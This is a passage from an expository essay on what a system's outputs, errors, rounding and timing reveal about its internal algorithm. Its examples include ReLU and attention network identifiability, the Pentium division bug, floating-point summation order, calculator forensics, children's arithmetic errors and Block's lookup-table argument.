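As before, reordering the neurons in a layer doesn't change the function, which is the permutation symmetry. ReLU also has a scaling symmetry, because ρ(λx) = λρ(x) for any positive λ. If we multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by λ and divide its outgoing weights by λ, the function stays the same. For example, 3ρ(2x − 4) and 6ρ(x − 2) are both 0 up to x = 2 and then rise with slope 6. An investigator who plots the output can find the bend at 2 and the change of slope, but can't tell whether the 6 comes from 3 × 2 or 6 × 1.

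Methods for recovering ReLU networks look for bends in the output, which mark the inputs where a neuron switches on or off. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) shows that this can often recover a network up to permutation and scaling, both in theory and in practice. The search has to cover the whole domain, since a bend at x = 10 has no effect on outputs for inputs below 10. For a tanh network, a short interval would be enough in principle.

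Some ReLU networks have symmetries beyond permutation and scaling. In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) proved that every architecture with at least two neurons in its input layer and in each hidden layer has a region of weight settings where the function fixes the weights up to permutation and scaling. They also constructed regions where the weights can vary continuously in other ways without changing the function, even though no neuron is superfluous. Neither kind of network is a rare exception. In *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) showed that checking each pair of consecutive layers isn't enough to tell whether a network's function fixes its weights, by building networks where this holds for every pair but not for the whole network.

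Networks of different depths can also compute the same function, as in this identity:

ρ(1 − ρ(1 − x)) = ρ(x) − ρ(x − 1).

We can check it in three cases:

- If x is below 0, then ρ(1 − x) = 1 − x. The left side is ρ(x), which is 0, and both terms on the right are 0.
- If x is between 0 and 1, the left side is again ρ(x), which is now x. The right side is x − 0 = x.
- If x is above 1, then ρ(1 − x) = 0 and the left side is ρ(1) = 1. The right side is x − (x − 1) = 1.

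Both sides clip x to the range from 0 to 1. The network on the left has two hidden layers with one neuron each, and the network on the right has one hidden layer with two neurons. Permutation and scaling never change the number of layers, so they can't turn one network into the other. The intermediate states also differ. When x changes from 5 to 6, the neurons on the left stay at 0 and 1, while those on the right go from 5 and 4 to 6 and 5. The two networks are extensionally equivalent on all the real numbers without being strongly equivalent, so even testing every real input can leave more than one possible procedure.

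Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Neural Networks by Many-Valued Logic*, found a way to describe all the ReLU networks that compute a given function, whatever their depth. They began with networks that have integer weights and biases and whose inputs and output lie between 0 and 1. They translate each network into a formula of Łukasiewicz logic, where a statement can have any truth value from 0 (false) to 1 (true). The basic operations of this logic are easy to write with ReLU:

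- "not x" is 1 − x;
- x ⊙ y, a form of "and", is ρ(x + y − 1);
- x ⊕ y, a form of "or", is 1 − ρ(1 − x − y), which equals x + y up to a maximum of 1.

The axioms of the logic then become rules for rewriting networks. One axiom is that x ⊙ (y ⊙ z) = (x ⊙ y) ⊙ z. For x = 0.9, y = 0.8 and z = 0.7, the left side combines 0.8 and 0.7 to get 0.5, then combines the result with 0.9 to get 0.4. The right side combines 0.9 and 0.8 to get 0.7, then combines the result with z to get 0.4. The logician C. C. Chang proved that the axioms are enough to derive any formula from any other with the same truth values. Zhang and Bölcskei use this to prove that a finite sequence of rewriting steps can turn any of these networks into any other that computes the same function, leaving aside trivial padding such as duplicate neurons. They extend the result to rational and real weights by adding operations to the logic.

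They also show that when only finitely many inputs count, the logic has additional axioms, so more networks become equivalent. For example, if the only inputs are 0 and 1, x ⊕ x = x is an axiom. A network that computes x ⊕ x, which is 2x capped at 1, is then equivalent to one that returns x. The input 0.5 separates them, because x ⊕ x gives 1.

### From weights to an algorithm

Konda (2026), in *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention*, gives a precise condition for such inferences. Within a class of networks, an investigator can infer a property from the function only if all the networks in the class that compute this function agree on that property. What she can infer from the outputs therefore depends heavily on what she assumes about the class. If the class contains ReLU networks of any depth, she cannot infer from the clipping function that a network has two hidden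 layers, because networks with a different number of hidden layers also compute it. If she already knows that the network has two hidden layers with one neuron each, she can then ask what can be inferred about its weights.

Even if the assumptions are right and she recovers every weight, she still has to work out what procedure the multiplications carry out, as she would if she had opened the device. For a large network, that is most of the work. An account of the algorithm should also ignore some differences in the weights, since few people would say that the 48 equivalent tanh networks use 48 different algorithms.

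In other respects, the weights contain too little information. A ReLU neuron with two incoming weights of 1 and a bias of 0 returns x + y for any non-negative x and y. An investigator who has the complete network and understands it still can't match it to any of the four adders, because addition is a single basic operation at this level of description. The same weights could be run by a digital computer that adds in binary with carries or by an analogue circuit that combines two electric currents.

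### Why these results do not carry over to language models

Most of the recovery results above assume that the investigator can vary the input continuously. A language model's users can supply only tokens, and no prompt lies halfway between "57" and "58". With a fixed vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, the number of possible inputs is finite, though enormous. Researchers who have the weights can replace tokens with arbitrary lists of numbers, but they don't need to recover the weights.

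A small example shows how much gaps between inputs can hide. Take any ReLU network with a single number as input, and add three hidden neurons that together contribute

ρ(x − 3) − 2ρ(x − 3.5) + ρ(x − 4)

to the output. This is 0 up to x = 3, rises to 0.5 at x = 3.5, returns to 0 at x = 4 and stays there. The new network differs from the old one between 3 and 4 but gives the same output for every whole number. We could also multiply the bump by any constant, so the values at whole numbers are compatible with infinitely many functions on the real numbers.

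Most language models are transformers, which contain attention layers as well as layers of ordinary neurons. An attention layer replaces each token's list of numbers with a weighted average of the lists for the tokens it attends to, and scores for pairs of tokens determine the weights. The layer computes these scores using the product of its query and key matrices. Many pairs of matrices have the same product, just as 2 × 3 and 6 × 1 both equal 6, so different query and key matrices can give the same scores. In *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) found that rotary positional encoding, a common way of representing each token's position, leaves far fewer such symmetries than an older encoding does.

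*Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (January 2026) listed the identifiability of deep nonlinear attention networks as an open problem. Konda has since solved an important case, for networks that consist only of attention layers, with one set of scores per layer and real-valued inputs. Except in special cases, the network's input-output function determines each layer's product of query and key matrices, expressed in the coordinates of the original input, but not the two matrices themselves. In one such case, a three-layer network receives two tokens, and its second layer makes their lists of numbers identical. The third layer averages these identical lists, so its scores have no effect on the output and no input can reveal them.

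Even when the function determines the scores, their effect can be too small to measure. Konda expanded the function as a power series around the zero input. The last layer's scores first appear in terms of degree 3, 7, 19 and 55 for networks with one, two, three and four layers, respectively. If the inputs are around 0.1, a term of degree 55 is around 10⁻⁵⁵ times its coefficient and would usually be lost to a computer's rounding.

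Finer outputs can reveal something about the internals of full-sized language models, even when the inputs are tokens. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) considers two models that give the same logits for every input. Each model computes every logit as a weighted sum of a list of numbers in its final layer, using fixed weights. Suppose the first model's list has two entries, p and q, and the logits for three tokens are p, q and p + q. The logits then reveal p and q directly. If the second model's list also has two entries, they must be a reversible recombination of p and q, such as p + q and p − q, possibly with constants added. Lee and Kondor prove this for lists of any length, provided that the two lists have the same length and neither contains redundant entries.

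This result concerns only the final layer, and the two models may have quite different architectures and weights before it. Even if both give the same logits for every addition prompt, one could compute the input to its final layer by passing a carry and the other by combining remainders.

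## Evidence from errors and rounding

So far, the four adders have followed their instructions perfectly. Real devices and people make mistakes, and a mistake in the middle of a calculation often gives a wrong answer that depends on the method. If one intermediate value is wrong and every later step works correctly, the answer is whatever those steps produce from the wrong value. Extensionally equivalent procedures can have different intermediate values, so they can agree on every correct answer and still produce different wrong ones.

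### Wrong answers to 57 + 68

Here is what one slip can do to each adder when the correct answer is 125:

- Column addition can lose a carry. Without the carry to the tens, that column gives 5 + 6 = 11 and the answer is 115. If the carry to the hundreds disappears instead, the answer is 25.
- Counting on can miss a count, which gives 124, or make one too many, which gives 126.
- Addition by remainders should find remainder 5 modulo 8 and remainder 0 modulo 25. If the modulo-8 remainder comes out as 6, the recovery formula gives 25 × 6 + 176 × 0 = 150, so an error of 1 in this remainder shifts the answer by 25. If the modulo-25 remainder comes out as 1, the formula gives 25 × 5 + 176 × 1 = 301, which leaves 101 after division by 200. This answer is too low by 24.
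- The stored table can have a corrupted entry, which could contain any number at all.

A single wrong answer can therefore distinguish two algorithms that 10,000 correct answers couldn't. Suppose a remainder adder answers this question with 150 instead of 125 once in 400 tries, because its modulo-8 remainder sometimes comes out one too high. An adder that counts on would have to make 25 counts too many to give the same answer. If that happens once in a million tries, a single answer of 150 favours remainders over counting by 2,500 to 1.

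Which questions a system gets wrong can also help identify its algorithm. If an adder starts at the first number and counts up by the second, missing 1% of its counts at random, it gets 68 + 2 right about 98% of the time but 2 + 68 only about half the time, because the first sum takes 2 counts and the second takes 68. Column addition takes the same steps for both sums. If it tends to drop carries, it fails only on sums that involve a carry. A lookup table with one corrupted entry fails only on that entry's pair of inputs.

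Different slips can produce the same answer, though. A column adder that loses the carry to the hundreds returns 25, and so might a remainder adder that stores its modulo-8 remainder in binary. If a fault turns the leading 1 of the correct remainder 5 (101) into 0, the remainder becomes 1 and the formula gives 25 × 1 + 176 × 0 = 25. If the fault is permanent, the investigator can tell the two adders apart by asking for 30 + 40. The column adder returns 70 because there is no carry to lose. The remainder adder turns the correct remainder 6 (110) into 2 (010) and returns 170.

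A mistake can also predate the calculation. If a clerk forgot a carry and wrote 115 in the stored table, the adder will look up that answer without adding any columns. The mistake is then evidence of how the clerk added.

### How the Pentium divided

In 1994, an engineer studied the divisions that Intel's Pentium processor got wrong and worked out from them how it did division. The Pentium, released in 1993, used SRT division, named after Sweeney, Robertson and Tocher, who each invented it independently.

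SRT is a form of long division. In ordinary long division, we choose a digit of the quotient, subtract that multiple of the divisor, multiply the remainder by 10 and repeat. The Pentium worked in base 4 ("radix 4"), so it multiplied by 4 instead, and it chose each digit from −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Multiplying by these digits is easy in hardware, and a negative digit can correct an earlier digit that was slightly too high.

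Edelman (1997), in *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug*, writes the method as a short formula. Let d be the divisor and p₀ the number to be divided. At each step, the chip chooses a digit qₖ and computes

pₖ₊₁ = 4(pₖ − qₖd).

The quotient is q₀ + q₁/4 + q₂/16 and so on. A digit is acceptable if the new p lies between −8d/3 and 8d/3. Outside that range, later digits can't make up the difference, since even an endless run of 2s adds up to only 2 + 2/4 + 2/16 + … = 8/3.

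Edelman's example is 1.875 ÷ 1:

- The digit 2 gives 4(1.875 − 2) = −0.5.
- The digit −1 gives 4(−0.5 + 1) = 2.
- The digit 2 gives 4(2 − 2) = 0, and the division is finished.

The quotient is 2 − 1/4 + 2/16 = 1.875. But 0 would also have been acceptable as the second digit. The next p would then have been −2, the third digit −2, and the quotient 2 − 2/16, which is also 1.875. So a correct quotient doesn't show which digits the chip chose.

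The Pentium found each digit in a lookup table, using only the first few bits of p and d. Five entries that should have contained 2 contained 0. When a division reached one of them, p was just below 8d/3, so subtracting nothing and multiplying by 4 put it far outside the permitted range, and the remaining digits were wrong.

The chip also delayed carries to save time. It stored p as two numbers that add up to p, one for the column digits and one for the carries. In decimal, this carry-save form of 57 + 68 would be 15 and 110.

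### What Coe inferred from the wrong quotients

In October 1994, the mathematician Thomas Nicely reported that his Pentium got 1 ÷ 824,633,702,441 wrong. Andreas Kaiser then had a Pentium compute the reciprocals of about 25 billion random numbers and posted the 23 numbers whose reciprocals came out wrong. Tim Coe, a chip designer who had worked on floating-point hardware, saw the list in an internet newsgroup.

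As Coe recounts in *Inside the Pentium FDIV Bug* (1995), he wrote the numbers in binary and found a pattern in all but two of them. Each was slightly less than 3 times a power of 2, and the gaps were also regular. Three of Kaiser's numbers, for example, are just below 3 × 2⁴²:

| Failing number | Distance below 3 × 2⁴² | Approximately |
|---|---|---|
| 13,194,134,824,767 | 4,708,545 | 1149.5 × 4⁶ |
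| 13,194,138,356,107 | 1,177,205 | 1149.6 × 4⁵ |
| 13,194,139,238,995 | 294,317 | 1149.7 × 4⁴ |

Coe reasoned that the gap must create a pattern in the remainder that triggers the fault. If a gap four times smaller also triggers it, the chip must be multiplying the remainder by 4 in each cycle, so that the pattern from the smaller gap reaches the critical position one cycle later. Multiplying by 4 means producing two bits of the quotient per cycle. This roughly agreed with Intel's published figure of 39 cycles for the longest divisions, since 64 bits take 32 cycles, and starting, rounding and finishing take a few more.

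The rarity of the errors was a second clue. Intel had put the rate at about 1 in 10 billion random divisions. Coe knew that carry-save arithmetic can build up long runs of 1s in the same positions of both stored numbers, but only after a very specific series of steps. He couldn't think of any other way for the fault to be so rare, and concluded that the chip kept its remainder in carry-save form. This inference and his assumption that the digits were −2 to 2 both depended on his knowledge of how engineers design dividers, as well as on the errors.

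Coe wrote a program that imitated the supposed divider and used it to search for the smallest pair of whole numbers that would produce an error as early as possible in the division. It predicted an error for 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727. He had no Pentium, so he tried the division on one at a computer shop. The correct quotient is about 1.33382, but the Pentium gave about 1.33374. When he multiplied that quotient by 3,145,727, the result was 256 too low.

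This was much stronger evidence than the fit to Kaiser's list, because Coe chose the division before seeing its result. At a failure rate of 1 in 10 billion, a division picked for an unrelated reason would almost certainly have come out right. He later predicted failures for several other kinds of divisor, and the Pentium got all of those test divisions wrong. It also correctly performed a couple of divisions between them for which his model predicted no failure.

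The failures also showed where the chip changed from one quotient digit to the next. In the program in Coe's post *Re: Glaring FDIV bug in Pentium!* (1994), comments beside these thresholds list the failed divisions that indicated them. For example, the failure of 5,244,795 ÷ 3,932,159 indicated one threshold between the digits 0 and 1.

Coe's model predicted the Pentium's errors correctly, but it worked differently from the chip. It chose digits by a series of comparisons, while the Pentium used a table, which Coe learned only later from Intel. The model also detected the fault one cycle too early. When certain bits appeared in the remainder, it subtracted an amount that reproduced the Pentium's wrong answers, although Coe couldn't think of a design error that would have this effect. After reading Intel's report in December, he realised that those bits always led the chip to choose the digit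 2 and then, one cycle later, to reach a missing table entry.

### What the Pentium's errors left open

Pratt (2005), in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, used a version of Coe's model to test how much the Pentium's errors revealed about its algorithm. He changed the thresholds between digits and checked whether the model made the same errors as the Pentium. Apart from the faulty uppermost threshold, which was one step too low in the chip, every setting he tried produced errors that the Pentium did not make. The errors also showed that the chip stored p with at least 68 bits.

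The errors could not show how finely the table divided up the divisors. The five leading bits of a divisor between 1 and 2 allow 16 possibilities, and Intel's report described a table with 16 columns. Coe had suggested that the chip merged these into six groups, which would have worked and made the table much smaller. Pratt found that both designs would produce the same errors.

The choice affects how much else can be inferred from the errors. The faults affected divisors in only five of the 16 columns. If the chip used six groups, with neighbouring columns sharing thresholds, an error in one column was evidence about its whole group rather than about that column alone. Edelman, who assumed 16 separate columns, pointed out that the bug was the only reason the digits in the overlap regions were known, and that they were known only for the five faulty columns. In the other columns, either of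 two digits would have given correct quotients.

Shirriff (2024), in *Intel's $475 million error*, examined the chip under a microscope and reconstructed all 2,048 entries of the table from the pattern of transistors. The table had 16 columns, so Coe's suggestion of six groups was wrong.

He also found that 16 entries were missing, not five. Where two digits were acceptable, Intel's table happened to use the higher one, which kept p away from the edge of the table. Carry-save arithmetic still let rare divisions reach five of the missing entries, but no division could reach the other 11. A chip missing only those 11 would have given the same quotients as one with a complete table, so testing divisions could not have distinguished the two.

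To repair the table, Intel corrected the five harmful entries and also put 2 in all the unused ones. This simplified the table, so its circuit needed 74 rows of transistors instead of 112. Correcting the five entries alone would have produced the same quotients with a different circuit.

Shirriff also disputes Intel's explanation that a script failed to copy some entries into the hardware. The missing entries follow a boundary that someone had wrongly lowered, so Shirriff thinks the table was wrong before anyone copied it. Pratt had suspected this from the errors alone. Shirriff's explanation better accounts for why these particular entries were missing, but it is still an inference about events that neither the chip nor its outputs record directly.

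The wrong answers remained useful even after Shirriff could see the circuits. The adder that prepares p for the table is 8 bits wide, but when he simulated a divider that used all 8 bits, the bug disappeared. Coe's analysis of the errors had implied 7 bits. Fixing the lowest input bits at 0 would explain the mismatch, but Shirriff sees no reason to build the adder that way. He has not examined the circuit that feeds the adder, so he leaves the question open.

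### Rounding and the order of a sum

The Pentium's mistakes came from a fault, but a computer that works as intended also makes small errors when it rounds. In exact arithmetic, the order in which we add a list of numbers doesn't affect the total, so all orders are extensionally equivalent. Floating-point arithmetic stores only a limited number of significant digits, so it rounds after most additions. Different orders produce different intermediate sums, and rounding these can make the totals differ.

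Half-precision numbers have 11 significant binary digits. Between 512 and 1,024 they are 0.5 apart, and between 1,024 and 2,048 they are 1 apart. Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Floating-Point Accumulation Orders in Software/Hardware Implementations*, give this example:

- (0.5 + 512) + 512.5 = 512.5 + 512.5 = 1,025, with no rounding.
- 0.5 + (512 + 512.5) = 0.5 + 1,024 = 1,024. The sum in brackets should be 1,024.5, but the computer rounds it to 1,024 and then does the same with the final sum.

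Someone who knows only that the total is 1,024 can exclude the first order. Xie and colleagues built a tool called FPRev that uses rounding to recover the complete order of additions in a longer sum. It needs only the totals that the program returns for specially chosen inputs, not the program's source code.

FPRev sets two of the numbers to a huge number M and its negative, −M, and the rest to 1. M is so large that adding a few 1s to it makes no difference after rounding. Any 1 that the program adds to M or −M before combining the two is therefore lost. M and −M cancel to 0, so the final total is the number of 1s that join the sum after the cancellation.

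Take a program that adds eight numbers, a to h, in this order:

(((a + b) + (c + d)) + (e + f)) + (g + h).

Suppose c is M, e is −M and the rest are 1. The program adds a + b = 2 and c + d = M, and the 2 is lost to rounding when it adds these sums. Next, e + f gives −M, which cancels M. Only g and h are left, so the total is 2. Subtracting this total from 8 gives 6, the number of inputs in the smallest bracketed group that contains both c and e.

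An investigator who doesn't know the order can reconstruct it from such totals. With M at a, she gets:

| Position of −M | Total | Size of smallest group containing both |
|---|---|---|
| b | 6 | 2 |
| c or d | 4 | 4 |
| e or f | 2 | 6 |
| g or h | 0 | 8 |

The group of 2 means that the program adds a and b together first. Both c and d join them in a group of 4, so the program must add c and d together before adding their sum to a + b. If it had added c on its own, the group containing a and c would have had 3 members. By the same reasoning, e + f joins next and g + h last. We have recovered the whole order with seven tests, and can draw it as a tree with the inputs at the tips and an addition at each fork.

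Xie and colleagues prove that this works in general. If two trees differ, some pair of inputs has a different group size in each, so placing M and −M on that pair gives different totals. The simplest version of their method tests every pair, which takes n(n − 1)/2 tests for n numbers. FPRev skips tests whose results follow from earlier ones and sometimes needs only n − 1.

A brute-force search would list possible orders of addition and compare each with the program on random inputs. Even with the numbers kept in sequence, there are 429 ways to bracket eight numbers and 9,694,845 for sixteen. Brute force could take over 24 hours for sixteen numbers, while FPRev needed less than a hundredth of a second, and about one second for 8,192 numbers. Random inputs are also less reliable, because two different orders can give the same total on every input tried.

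Xie and colleagues used FPRev on widely used software libraries whose developers had not documented the order of additions. NumPy, a Python library, added the numbers in a list in the same order on three processors. But when it multiplied an 8 × 8 matrix by a vector, two of the processors added the even-numbered and odd-numbered products separately and then combined the two sums, while the third added all eight products in sequence.

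These results are as strong as the uniqueness theorems for tanh networks and, like them, depend on assumptions. FPRev assumes that the program adds in a fixed order, whatever the values, and that the huge numbers behave as described. A program that changed its order when it detected a huge number and its negative would defeat the test. Some features of a program also have no effect on rounding. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) notes that swapping the two inputs of an addition never changes the result, nor does changing how many steps ahead the program fetches data.

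Tensor cores, the parts of NVIDIA graphics processors that multiply matrices, add several products at once, so there is no order to find within each group. For half-precision matrix multiplication, FPRev found trees in which each fork joins 5 branches on the V100 processor, 9 on the A100 and 17 on the H100. This agrees with earlier tests suggesting that these chips add groups of 4, 8 or 16 products to a running total in one operation.

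Chosen inputs can also show how a tensor core rounds within such a group. *Hawkeye* (2026) describes tests that add 1, −1 and a tiny third product. The 1 and −1 cancel, but their size limits how many digits of the third product the tensor core keeps. If we measure that product in units of the last digit kept, the common rounding rules predict:

| Rounding rule | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
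| Always up | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Always down | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| To the nearest, with ties to the even digit | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Towards zero | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The tensor core returned 0, 0 and 1, so it drops the extra digits. No single test would have been enough, since three of the four rules give 0 for an input of 0.5.

Yang and colleagues rebuilt the arithmetic of cuBLAS, NVIDIA's closed library for matrix multiplication, for three processors. Their version matched the library's results in every bit, except where they had found a bug in cuBLAS. They used measurements of how the library behaved while running, as well as its outputs. Further tests can still contradict a model that has matched every test so far. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025) reports that further tests on the V100 led to a different model from the one earlier researchers had inferred.

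An investigator with a more modest aim can use rounding to recognise a known system. In *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2024) used a machine learning model's inputs and outputs to identify the type of graphics processor running it. They were right between 83.9% and 100% of the time in a white-box setting, where the tester has access to the model itself. Their method requires examples from each type of processor, but not an explanation of how any of them calculates.

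### Calculators that share a mistake

Mike Sebastian, a calculator collector, developed a simple test of the same kind in the 1970s. *The Calculator Forensics Algorithm* (Sebastian, 2000) describes how the user sets a calculator to degrees, enters 9 and presses sin, cos, tan, arctan, arccos and arcsin. The last three functions undo the first three, so the exact answer is 9. But the sine of 9° is about 0.156, and the cosine of 0.156° is about 0.999996. The useful information is now in the last few digits, so rounding loses about five digits of precision.

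Several early Texas Instruments models return 9.000004661314. Hewlett-Packard models from the HP-28C to the HP-48GX return 8.99999864267. Many later calculators from different companies return 8.99999863704, which suggests that they share a chip design or at least the same routines. The Soviet MK-37 and an early Rockwell calculator both return 10.4382, and their keyboards have the same layout. An unusual error shared by two devices is good evidence of a common origin, because independent designs are unlikely to produce exactly the same error.

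The result is weaker evidence about the algorithm, because it depends both on how many digits the calculator keeps and on how well its routines approximate the functions, and one number isn't enough to separate these causes. Some newer calculators return exactly 9, which leaves no error to compare. Sebastian thinks they calculate with about 24 digits and then round more cleverly. The alternative is to open the case and read the label on the chip. In *Calculator Forensics* (2000), Sebastian warns that this can damage the calculator and that the label may not help, since the chip in one of his is marked only "IC".

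### Children who follow the wrong rule

Children's arithmetic mistakes can also show what procedure they use. *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) describes a pupil who answers 1,345 to 328 + 917. The units give 15, so the pupil writes 5 and carries 1. The tens give 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. The hundreds should give 12, but the pupil adds the old carry again and writes 13. A child who counts carries on their fingers might do this by forgetting to fold the fingers back down. The hypothesis predicts particular wrong answers to new sums, so a teacher can test it.

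On 57 + 68, this pupil would correctly answer 125. The old carry can cause an error only when there is a third column. The faulty procedure is therefore extensionally equivalent to correct column addition for all numbers from 0 to 99, and a teacher who set only two-digit sums would never see the mistake.

Brown and colleagues found a pattern in another pupil's errors, which his teacher had thought were random. Whenever a column added up to ten or more, he wrote the carry digit and forgot the units digit, so he would answer 11 to 57 + 68. But he answered 17 + 8 correctly, even though it also has a carry. The researchers suspected that he did easy sums by counting up from the larger number, perhaps on his fingers. If so, his mistakes revealed his method only for the harder sums.

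Brown and Burton developed the programs BUGGY and DEBUGGY to diagnose pupils' errors in subtraction. The programs look for an error, or a combination of errors, that reproduces a pupil's answers. According to *Repair Theory* (Brown and VanLehn, 1980), researchers used them to analyse the work of thousands of pupils and compile an extensive catalogue of systematic errors.

Wrong answers can identify a faulty procedure only if the questions distinguish it from other possible ones. Suppose a child answers 52 − 17 with 45. She may have subtracted the smaller digit from the larger in each column, giving 7 − 2 = 5 and 5 − 1 = 4. Or she may have borrowed ten for the units and forgotten to take it from the tens, giving 12 − 7 = 5 and 5 − 1 = 4. The question 52 − 19 would distinguish the two, because the first procedure gives 47 and the second gives 43.

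Many children's mistakes don't fit any rule in the programs. Orey and Burton (1992) report in *The Trouble With Error Patterns* that programs of this kind had failed to diagnose about half the children they analysed. Some of those children may have used rules that nobody had listed, while others may have been careless or changed their method between questions. The same uncertainty affects studies of carry errors in language models.

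### Noise has to reach the intermediate steps

An investigator whose device never makes mistakes could try to cause some, but not every disturbance helps identify the algorithm. Suppose a damaged keypad sometimes changes 57 to 58, or a damaged display changes 125 to 126. All four adders would give the same wrong answers equally often, because the damage affects only the procedure's input or output, and each adder still correctly adds the numbers it receives.

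Disturbing the intermediate steps is more useful. Engineers can do this to an electronic adder by lowering its voltage or reading its output before the circuit has finished. A ripple-carry adder is a binary version of column addition in which each column waits for a carry from the one before. *Energy Efficient Near-Threshold Voltage Massive MIMO Computing* (2026) simulated an 8-bit ripple-carry adder at low voltage. The highest bit of the sum was more error-prone than the lowest, which doesn't depend on any earlier carry. An error in an intermediate carry can pass through several columns to the highest bit.

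*Privacy Leakages in Approximate Adders* (2018) compared a simulated 32-bit ripple-carry adder with two designs that work out carries in parallel, a carry-lookahead adder and a Han-Carlson adder. All three add correctly if they have enough time. The simulation shortened the time available, measured in picoseconds (trillionths of a second), until a given share of the answers was wrong:

| Share of wrong answers | Ripple-carry | Carry-lookahead | Han-Carlson |
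|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 653 | 345 | 355 |
| 5% | 526 | 325 | 335 |

Raising the error rate from 1% to 5% took a cut of 127 picoseconds in the time allowed for the ripple-carry adder, but only 20 for each of the parallel designs. Only a few sums need a carry to travel through many columns, so the ripple-carry adder's errors increase gradually as the time gets shorter. The Han-Carlson adder has many paths of nearly the same length, which fail at nearly the same time limit. The size of the cut therefore distinguishes the ripple-carry adder from the parallel designs, but not the parallel designs from each other.

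The wrong sums themselves can provide further evidence. *Mathematical Modeling of General Inaccurate Adders* (2016) analysed a Kogge-Stone adder, another parallel design, that had too little time to finish. Errors from separate chains of carries combined in ways that cannot occur in a ripple-carry adder, however long each column takes.

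## Evidence from running time and memory

Adders that never make mistakes can still differ in how long they take to answer. Suppose the investigator times the adders, and each adder takes a fixed time per step. Counting on takes 3 steps for 57 + 3 but 57 steps for 3 + 57, while the other three adders do the same amount of work for both.

Reading the question and displaying the answer also take time, so she can't rely on ratios alone. She can instead plot the time against the second number. If the points lie on a rising straight line, its slope is the time per count. If the line is flat, the adder doesn't count on, at least not at a steady speed.

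She can separate column addition from the other two by asking about longer numbers. An adder that handles one column at a time should need about ten times as many steps for 20-digit numbers as for 2-digit ones. Carries may also take extra time, which would make 57 + 68 slower than 52 + 34. The remainder method and the table are harder to tell apart, because each takes the same number of steps for every question in the domain. She would have to know how long the hardware takes for a lookup and for an addition.

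In *What is Cognitive Science?*, Pylyshyn uses a calculator to show which questions about timing concern the algorithm. The calculator takes longer to find the logarithm of a large number than of a small one, although addition takes equally long for both, and it is especially fast at the logarithm of 1. Explaining these differences requires knowing the calculator's method, including whether it stores some answers, whereas faint printing has a physical explanation.

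A hypothesis about the method predicts times only if it includes an assumption about how long each step takes. Many psychological theories include no such assumption. *Place of time in cognition* (2020) points out, for example, that a model of how people sort things into categories may contain nothing about how long the sorting takes.

### What a memory limit rules out

The table of 10,000 sums fits on any computer, but the table grows quickly as the numbers get longer. There are 10¹⁰ whole numbers with up to ten digits, so a table covering every pair of them needs 10²⁰ entries. Each sum takes up to 35 bits, so the whole table takes about 3.5 × 10²¹ bits. A neural network with a trillion weights of 16 bits each has 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, about 200 million times too few to hold the table.

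Even if such a network used all its memory to store sums, a random ten-digit question would have only about a 1 in 200 million chance of being in its table. A few correct answers to such questions would therefore be strong evidence that the network doesn't rely on a table of complete sums. They wouldn't be evidence against a table of unlimited size.

Time limits can also rule out procedures. If a device adds by counting up by ones, at a billion counts per second, it could need 10 seconds to add a ten-digit number and about 3,000 years to add a 20-digit one, so a device of that speed that answers at once isn't adding this way.

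Neither limit rules out lookups altogether. A device could store the million sums of two numbers from 0 to 999 and use column addition for longer numbers, looking up three-digit blocks and carrying between them. It would add two ten-digit numbers with at most four lookups, plus the work of carrying. The investigator has ruled out one large table, but she still doesn't know how large the device's smaller tables are.

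### Block's conversation machine

A memory limit may answer the argument that outputs can't identify an algorithm, or it may only get around it in practice. The philosopher Ned Block considered this question for a much larger table in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), where he argued against the idea that intelligence is just the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone types.

Block imagines that programmers list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible. When an interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and returns its second sentence. When the interrogator then types C, the machine picks a conversation that begins with A, its own reply and C, and returns the fourth sentence. It would respond sensibly for the whole hour, but Block thinks it would have "the intelligence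 of a toaster", because the programmers had thought of every reply in advance.

One objection to Block's machine is that nobody could build it. Block takes an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical 20-word sentences and assumes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe.

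Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible. If intelligence means the capacity to respond sensibly, anything with that capacity would be intelligent, so one imaginary counterexample is enough to refute the definition. He also suggests ways to save memory, such as storing shared openings only once or limiting the conversation to the 850 words of Basic English. He admits that these only postpone the point at which there are too many conversations to store.

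One could change the definition to require that a system respond sensibly without exponential growth in the resources it uses. Block considers this a concession to his view, because the new definition includes a condition on what happens inside the system. *Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes his conclusion on other grounds, arguing that the machine's lack of intelligence depends on its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes.

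The investigator with an adder wants to know how an actual device works, not to define a word, so she can dismiss a lookup table that won't fit inside it. This doesn't weaken the argument about outputs, because she is also using evidence about the device's size.

### Timing children's addition

Psychologists have used response times to study how children add. *An Investigation of Some Counting Algorithms for Simple Addition Problems* (Groen, 1967) compared several counting models using data from first-graders. Each model describes a counter that starts at some number and goes up by ones. For 2 + 6, a child who starts from 0 and counts out both numbers makes 8 counts. A child who starts from the first number makes 6, and one who starts from the larger number makes 2. The last procedure is called the "min" model because the number of counts equals the minimum of the two numbers.

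*Some counting models for first grade performance data on simple addition facts* describes an experiment in which children answered the same problems on several days and had to respond as quickly as possible on the last two. The analysis concentrated on the third day, when the children were used to the task. Errors would have been another way to test the models, but the children made too few that day for a systematic comparison.

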